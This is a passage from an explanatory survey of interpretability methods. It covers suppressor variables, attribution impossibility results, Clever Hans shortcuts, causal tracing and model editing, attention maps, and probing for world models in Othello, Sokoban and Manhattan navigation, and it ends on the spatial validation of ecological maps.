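The best classifier subtracts this estimate and diagnoses the disease if x₁ − 1.01x₂ is positive. Scaling both weights by the same amount doesn't change any diagnosis, so we can scale them until their squares add up to 1:

f(x) = 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂

The unrelated measurement has slightly more weight than the informative one because using it improves accuracy. The best classifier is right about 87% of the time with x₁ alone and about 97% of the time with both measurements.

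For a patient with the disease whose noise terms are both −0.8, the inputs are x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −0.8. Gradient times input gives x₁ a heat of 0.14 and x₂ a heat of 0.57, so four fifths of the score comes from a measurement unrelated to the disease.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) showed in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that, for this classifier, the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and both usual versions of Shapley values all put heat on x₂. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because setting x₂ to its average of 0 lowers the accuracy from 97% to 87%, so heat on x₂ passes the test.

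The few methods that gave x₂ no heat all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, this covariance is about 0.91 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The model subtracts everything in x₁ that covaries with x₂, so its output does not covary with x₂.

Haufe and colleagues expect suppressors to be common in real data. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct for this. In photographs, the lighting or the weather could be a suppressor.

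### What follows for diagnosis and discovery

People often judge a model by whether its heatmap agrees with what experts know. A doctor who sees heat on a measurement known to be unrelated to a disease may conclude that the model is wrong, although that measurement may be what makes the model accurate. Heat on a protected attribute such as sex is also ambiguous. A hiring model may favour one sex, or it may use sex to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another input. Haufe and colleagues note that one can't tell from the heatmap alone which of these the model is doing.

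In research, the danger is a false discovery. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) warn in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that readers will typically take a highlighted brain region for a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. The model may be using the region only as a measurement of noise. Repeating the analysis may not reveal the mistake, because the heatmap will highlight a stable suppressor every time.

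A heatmap can still suggest what to investigate. Before treating a highlighted feature as a discovery, a researcher should check whether it is associated with the disease, preferably in new data. This check would rule out x₂ in the example. An association would not show whether the feature causes the disease, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

### Is heat on a suppressor an error?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that the model depends on x₂, which is a natural reason to think a faithful map has to show it. But they distinguish the inputs that influence the model's decision, here x₁ and x₂, from those statistically related to the target, here only x₁. As in the *XAI-TRIS* benchmark, they call only the second group important, because people tend to read the maps that way.

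A map without x₂ would misrepresent the model, though. Suppose another hospital uses different equipment, and the two noise terms are no longer correlated. Subtracting 1.01x₂ now adds noise instead of removing it, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 81%, worse than the 87% from x₁ alone. A developer who saw only the Pattern map would not know that the model depended on x₂. Checking whether a model will work elsewhere therefore requires a map that includes the suppressor, even though a map used to look for signs of a disease should leave it out.

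This definition can also miss inputs that are informative only in combination. In the matching-shape task of *XAI-TRIS*, neither shape is informative by itself, so a rule applied to one input at a time would classify both as unimportant, although together they determine the answer.

### Removing suppressors from a map

Pattern was designed for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* extends it to other models with a method called PatternLocal. It starts from the weights w that LIME or a similar method assigns near one input. It then applies these weights to training examples, giving more influence to those near the input, and calls the results ỹ. The heat on input j is

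aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable. An input that doesn't vary with ỹ gets no heat, whatever its weight.

The paper illustrates this with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier uses x₃ to remove d from the other two. At s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 1, the gradient is proportional to (2, 1, −1), so a gradient heatmap highlights the suppressor x₃. The paper derives a PatternLocal map proportional to (2, 1, 0).

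That derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but giving nearby examples more influence changes them. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d each have a variance of 1, and an example's influence falls with distance along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The map is then proportional to (2, 1.27, −0.36), so x₃ keeps about a third of its heat. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the map approaches the ordinary gradient, so describing the model closer to one input removes less of the suppressor.

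PatternLocal did well overall on the *XAI-TRIS* pictures. It clearly beat the other methods in the matching-shape task and for moving shapes on backgrounds of unrelated noise. On smooth backgrounds, which contain suppressors, it located the moving shapes much better than other attribution methods but no better than simple edge filters, and sometimes worse. In sample brain scans with artificial lesions that had no clear edges, the filters failed and PatternLocal's heat was closer to the lesions than LIME's.

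In these tests, the researchers tuned each method's settings to bring its maps as close as possible to the planted answers. This gave every method an advantage it would not have in practice, because nobody has such answers for real scans. PatternLocal also needs training examples similar to the one it explains, with corresponding parts in the same positions, which is often true of medical scans but usually not of holiday photographs.

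### What attributions cannot predict about the model

Suppose we set the world aside and only ask how the output will respond if someone edits an input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

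- Completeness, introduced earlier with integrated gradients: the attributions add up to the change from the baseline's average output.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, have both.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough that a model's behavior within the range doesn't determine its behavior elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

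Now choose any two ways the model might behave in that range, such as rising and falling as the pixel gets brighter. Consider any rule that decides between them using only the attributions. Its specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour and its sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

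A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Three models that each take a single pixel as input show why. The pixel's brightness is 3 and the baseline is black (0), so by completeness its attribution equals the model's score at 3 minus its score at 0.

| Model | Score at 3 | Score at 0 | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | Score rises |
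| min(2x, 5 − x) | 2 | 0 | 2 | Score falls |
| x − 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | Score rises |

The first two models have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. The first and third behave identically near 3 but have different attributions, because they differ near black. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both.

The four-cell model f has the same problem. Integrated gradients from black gave cell 3 an attribution of 0, although brightening that cell would raise the score fastest. The map is correct as a comparison with black, but it doesn't predict how an edit would change the score.

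Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often this mistake matters in networks trained in the usual way, since the theorem covers only the worst case. On five tabular datasets and three image datasets, they used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, and whole regions might be easier in practice, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

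The theorem doesn't apply to some questions. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour. The gradient also reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline, but this reliability doesn't extend to larger changes. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative.

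The most direct way around the theorem is to edit the image and run the model on it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten watermark pixels and ask whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect about 90% of the time. Answering a more specific question takes far fewer runs. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on two X-rays, a handful of runs showed how much the markers mattered for those images.

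### The tag in the horse photographs

A heatmap can also start a sound causal argument. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately. The neural network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was hottest in the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the photograph's source.

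About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of them. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants of the competition that used these pictures noticed the tag for many years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but barely changed the neural network's. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

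The edits showed that the classifier depended on the tag, which the heatmap alone could only suggest. The photographs were needed to show that the tag was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but isn't what the model was meant to learn. Editing alone could not have ruled out a suppressor, because removing one also harms a model. These findings are enough to predict that the classifier will do badly on horse photographs without tags, though they are not evidence about horses.

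Researchers often call such models "Clever Hans" predictors. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the facial expressions of the people asking questions. He couldn't answer without seeing their faces.

Someone looking through heatmaps one at a time can miss a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a program to group similar heatmaps. For the Fisher vector classifier, it sorted the horse photographs into four groups. The heat was on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on tags in the last two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

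The program also found a shortcut in the neural network, whose handling of horses had seemed sound. The network needed square pictures, so the software padded the borders, and the network had learned to use the mostly plain blue padding around aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. Changing how the software padded the borders strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the borders mattered.

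### Where a language model keeps a fact

Causal tracing produces a heatmap of a network's internal state by intervening on it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to ask where a language model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The program saves the activations for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer.
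2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the program copies one saved activation back into place and lets the model continue.

The heat for each token and layer is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In one example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.401, the heat there would be 0.4.

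Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect there came from the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Restoring their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

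Meng and colleagues inferred from this hot spot that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject. They supported the idea with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one such MLP to insert a new fact. ROME worked well, and many readers took the heatmap as a guide to where to edit a model.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works better at layers where the heat is higher. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly, then edited each fact at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between heat and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the heat raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored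 outside the layers that people usually edited, but the edits worked anyway.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the heat to explain. However, the result was similar for other measures of success and other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained much less. Across all the experiments, the heat explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

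The link was strongest when the researchers made the editing task resemble causal tracing by keeping the noise in the prompt and training the model to give the original answer anyway. The heat then explained about 3% more of the variation, which was statistically significant but still of little use for choosing a layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where activations carry information about the answer, whereas an editor needs to know where changing the weights will alter the answer. These places can differ because each layer adds its contribution to a running total. If layer 15 adds 3 points in favour of "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 5 points in favour of "Paris" can make the model answer "Paris" without changing layer 15. The heatmap may therefore correctly record what happened when the program restored each activation and still be a poor guide to editing.

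Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, found another problem with treating the hottest layer as the place where a fact is stored. They traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL using three wordings, and the hottest layer was 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. They tried only a few hand-picked prompts, but if a fact were stored in a single place, rewording the prompt shouldn't change that place.

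They also looked at how the model processed an edited fact. Normally, "South" (for "South Africa") became the leading continuation of "Elon Musk was born in" at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17 to change the answer to "Germany", "Germany" was already leading at layer 24. The edit changed the answer, but apparently not by replacing the old fact where the model normally retrieves it.

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit a model. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it as a widely adopted way to find where a model stores a fact, and *EngramEdit* (2026) as a way to identify the layer to edit or to justify a fixed choice of layer.

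The averaged heatmaps do contain some useful information. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in ordinary language models and in models that fill in masked words in any order. In both, heat was concentrated in early to middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and edits also worked best in roughly that region. But the best layers for editing did not exactly match the hottest ones, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits.

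## Do heatmaps read from inside a network show a map that the network uses?

Most readout maps, unlike causal tracing, are made without intervening on the network, so a heatmap of attention weights or of a probe's outputs can accurately show numbers that don't affect the network's answer.

### Attention weights drawn over an image

To update a token through attention, a transformer multiplies each available token's value (a list of numbers) by its attention weight and adds up the results. A vision-language model has tokens for pieces of the image as well as words, so software can draw the image tokens' weights over the picture as a heatmap.

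*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) describes one way to do this. For each token of the model's answer, the program takes the attention weights on the image tokens and normalises them. Image tokens have already exchanged information with one another, so each image token j has its own small map Vⱼ of the areas it drew on. The program combines these maps in proportion to the weights, averages over the n tokens of the answer and enlarges the result to the size of the picture:

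Attention map = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼVⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the normalised weight of answer token i on image token j. Averaging can hide a strong link between one word and one place. For example, an image token with a weight of 0.9 for one answer token and 0 for eight others has an average weight of 0.1.

A large weight also doesn't mean a large contribution. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two patches whose values are 0 and 10. The sum is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and all of it comes from the second patch, although the heatmap shows nine times as much weight on the first. High-norm tokens cause a related problem because they draw attention to plain background patches whose content they no longer hold.

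### Does attention explain a prediction?

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not an explanation. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they studied simple text models and found that the words with high attention weights were not necessarily those with large gradients. They also searched for other attention weights and found very different ones that barely changed the prediction. If both patches in the example had the value 5, weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would both give a sum of 5, so reversing the heatmap would not change the output.

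Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. The trained network may therefore never produce a given alternative set of weights. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one, a point that *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats in defence of its own attention scores. The weak correlation between attention weights and gradients isn't conclusive either, because the gradient for a saturated input can be close to zero even when that input matters.

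Even with this defence, someone reading a heatmap has little to rely on. If a map with the colours reversed explains the prediction equally well, a cold word may matter as much as a hot one. Removing words is a more informative test. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words and recorded how soon the classifier's decision changed. Attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone.

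*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed information from the image patches they attended to most, but that a sharp attention map was no sign of a correct answer. The study tested three families of models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. Across 3,090 answers, the correlation between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct was 0.001.

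*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), which reports the same near-zero correlation, also trained classifiers to predict from features of the attention maps whether an answer was correct. The classifiers were right 52% to 55% of the time, close to chance. A more elaborate probe of attention in one architecture reached an AUC of 0.725, but probing the models' other activations and checking whether repeated answers agreed both worked better.

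A model can attend to the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found this in the deep layers of several models, and highlighting the attended regions in the input improved the answers. In such cases, the heatmap shows where the evidence is in the picture but is a poor guide to the model's answer.

### A board read from activations

A probe can produce a map of something that the input never showed as a picture. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network received only lists of moves such as "C5, D6", without the rules or a board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any game that opened with C5 was still wrong only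 0.02% of the time.

To read the board, Li and colleagues took the 512 activations x for the latest move and trained a probe for each square:

p = softmax(Wx)

W is a table of 3 × 512 weights. Softmax turns the three results into probabilities that the square is black, white or empty. Colouring all 64 squares by their probability of being black gives a heatmap of the black discs.

This linear probe did badly. It was right 79.6% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with 73.3% on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer reached 98.3%, compared with 74.6% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

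In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) raised a linear probe's accuracy to as much as 99.6% by switching to the categories "mine, yours, empty", as mentioned earlier. Suppose the network records a disc as +1 if it belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it doesn't, and the turn as +1 for black and −1 for white. A disc is then black when the product of the two numbers is +1, but a linear probe can't compute that product because it can only add. A probe may therefore fail to read a map because researchers chose the wrong categories.

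The accuracy of their probes on an untrained network, about 35%, is a weak baseline for judging the 99.6%, because always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data. Choosing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is a fairer comparison, and it was right 61.8% of the time.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features in seven language models, with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. The features are therefore unlikely to be an oddity of one network or one labelled probe, but this doesn't establish whether or how the models use them.

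### When a readable map does no work

A strong probe may compute the map itself instead of reading it from the network. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a large enough probe that received only the moves could learn the rules and reconstruct the board perfectly, even if the network had never computed it. One check is to train the same probe on an untrained network. But random layers can make the moves harder to read, so a probe that fails on the untrained network may still compute part of the board when trained on the trained one.

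Hewitt and Liang proposed another check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each kind of word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe has to memorise them. They define

Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on a control task with random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its accuracy on the real task could come from memorisation. For maps, the control can be made by shuffling the locations. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly reassigned the targets of geographic probes ten times and compared the errors with those on the real task.

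Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe was about 94% accurate at labelling parts of speech and 74% accurate on the control task. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, which would suggest that it was unusually powerful, but other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The activations also identify the word itself, so a probe can learn random labels for words without being unusually powerful.

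Another check is whether the map was already in the input. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) cites a study in which three language models predicted city coordinates no better than fixed word lists built from which words occur together. The paper also separates sorting places into countries from ordering them within a country, because a real map needs both and word associations could supply much of the sorting.

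Even information that the network computed itself may not affect its output. If a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and outputs 3a₁, a probe can read a₂ perfectly, but changing a₂ won't change the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. A probe heatmap could therefore highlight activations that don't affect the answer and miss ones that do.

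One can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and running the rest of the network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that a removal should be complete and should leave unrelated information intact. Otherwise, the behaviour may stay the same because part of the property remains, or change because unrelated information was removed.

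### Editing the Othello board

Changing the map gives a more specific prediction than removing it. If the network uses the board that the probe reads, turning one white disc black in the activations should make the network predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues edited the activations by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the desired board, and α is the size of each step. They repeated the edit at successive layers because later layers also use earlier activations that still encode the old board.

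If the edited board allows N moves, the errors are the illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves plus the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, both scored against the edited board. For another 1,000 boards that legal play can never reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce the right moves on an impossible board, so this is strong evidence that the network uses the board encoded in its activations.

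Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

But the network may not depend on the board alone. From about the middle of the game, its move predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the board in the second half still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board affects the predictions even if another mechanism contributes.

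Li and colleagues also used their edits to make an attribution map. They changed the network's internal state for each square in turn and coloured the square by how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the hot squares were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. For a network trained on championship games, many other squares were also hot, as one would expect if strategy matters. These maps show what each square's representation contributes to a move, which the plain readout does not.

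### A planned route in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. Each of its three layers has 32 activations for every square of the grid. A linear probe took the 32 activations for one square and predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square and, if so, from which direction. A second probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. The predictions form connected routes when drawn as arrows.

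Most squares are never visited again, so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and averaged it over the five possible answers. For the agent's own steps, the probe on the last layer scored about 0.85, while a probe given the square's content in the game instead of the activations scored 0.23.

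This baseline is easy to beat, because a single square isn't enough to predict a route. When both probes were given a 3 × 3 area, the agent's probe scored about 0.90 and the baseline about 0.46. The wider view helped the baseline much more, which suggests that the agent already stored information from elsewhere on the board at each square. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the arrows became more accurate during the wait.

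They then edited the agent's planned route in 200 puzzles designed to have a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction that led along the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. They repeated this for a box's route in another 200 puzzles, and compared the results with those of similar-sized edits from probes with random weights.

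| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Without these edits as a control, the 56.2% in the first row would look like much stronger evidence than it is. The gaps in the last row are harder to explain if the agent doesn't use the route.

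The same method can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stored a list of actions for the next ten time steps. Probes for these actions did only slightly better than the baseline, although they had 64 times as many parameters as the probes for single squares.

### The streets of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew a map from a network's outputs instead of its activations. They trained transformers on routes between places in Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". They trained some models on shortest routes and others on random walks. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Probes correctly identified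 the current intersection 91% of the time for that model and 99% for the random-walk model.

A model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore tested whether their models allowed the same continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect.

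They also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 trips generated by the random-walk model, using real streets wherever the directions allowed it. The map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When they instead used correct trips with random errors added at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so scattered mistakes did not seem to explain the impossible streets. They concluded that the model had not recovered the street map.

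Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside the random-walk model. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they edited the activations, subtracting the direction for the taxi's current intersection and adding the direction for another one next to the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next move led to the goal from the new position. This never happened without the edit, and it happened in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

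The model made errors because its signal for the taxi's position on the map was sometimes too weak. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, and the signal for the current intersection weakens on long trips when the goal is still far away. The pattern for another intersection can then outweigh it and produce a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real location. In the test with two routes to one intersection, the activations indicated the correct intersection in all 146 pairs examined, including 94 on which the model failed the test. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

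Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-route model, and 17.1% in a model trained on slightly varied shortest routes. These models also performed poorly when forced to take detours. Replacing 1% of turns with random legal ones reduced the shortest-route model's valid trips from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still completed 74% of its trips when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

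Beckmann and colleagues also produced the most recognisable heatmap, a picture that looks like Manhattan, by predicting each intersection's latitude and longitude from the network's activations. The predictions explained 98.8% of the variation in both coordinates. But they did not show that the network uses these coordinates. Their edits show that it uses the identity of the intersection and a separate signal for the direction of the goal.

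### Left, right and other relations in language models

Researchers have begun to make similar edits in general language models. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found directions in the activations for relations such as "above" and "left of". Adding one of these directions just before the model answered changed the stated relation as intended 74.3% of the time. That figure may overstate the role of any internal map, because an edit at that point could simply make the word "left" more likely.

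A better test is to edit the activations for the object's name earlier in the text. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) did this, and the edits changed which of two opposite answers was more likely in a median of 64.6% of cases, clearly more often than noise of the same size did. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) added two more controls. Adding a vertical direction when the question was about left and right had almost no effect, and editing a word that did not name the object had almost none either.

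Other models fail such tests. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe could read spatial information from BAGEL, a model that handles images and text. But editing along the probe's direction had no specifically spatial effect. Removing several directions at once affected other abilities too, so the spatial information may be entangled with them.

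A heatmap over the picture can also miss where the model stores a spatial relation. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped activations between a picture and its mirror image. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the answer depended on activations at the words of the question, which such a heatmap doesn't show.

It is still unclear to what extent language models form a single map that they use for many questions. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) could explain at most 37% to 40% of the variation in spatial variables from the activations. Edits to the activations changed the answers, but different tasks mostly relied on different features. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied relations such as family trees and orders of age instead of physical space. By combining activations from different prompts,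 they found that models mainly stored links between pairs and joined them when a question required it, instead of placing everyone in a shared coordinate system. If models treat places the same way, a probe that outputs coordinates may produce a map that the network never forms.

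## When can a predicted map of real places be trusted?

People can check a predicted map of real places wherever they have measurements, but they usually make such a map because most places have none. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* estimates the mass of vegetation above and below ground. Forest inventories from some areas provided a comparison for the above-ground maps, but no reference measurements were available to validate the below-ground maps. According to the paper, nobody can quantify the accuracy of an individual pixel.

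### Why random test points flatter a map

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Suppose biomass has a correlation of 0.8 between forest plots 1 km apart and 0.1 between plots 100 km apart. A model that only takes the nearest measured plot's value and moves it towards the average will explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variation 1 km from a plot, but only 1% at 100 km. If researchers test the model on random plots from a densely measured area, nearly every test plot has a training plot next to it. The score will then be close to 64%, even if most of the map is far from any plot.

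Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured this effect with inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the biomass of each square kilometre from 36 satellite and environmental variables. Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km. They tested the model twice, first holding out random tenths of the data and then holding out each of 44 geographic clusters in turn.

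| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographic clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No predictors, always guessing the average | none | 82 |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass. In the second test, the model's error was only about 5% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

Ploton and colleagues also tested single pixels after removing all training data within a chosen radius. R² fell from 0.50 with no gap to about 0.15 at 50 km, and was close to zero beyond 100 km. A second model, given only each pixel's coordinates, did about as well as the first at every distance. The 36 variables could also predict a pixel's coordinates with a typical error of about 25 km. This lets the model use them to locate a pixel and assign it the biomass of its neighbours, without learning how climate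 or reflected light relates to biomass.

The same check casts doubt on a global map of nematode worms. The map's model had a reported R² of 0.86 with 73 predictors, but Ploton and colleagues got about 0.8 using only coordinates.

### When spatial tests are too harsh

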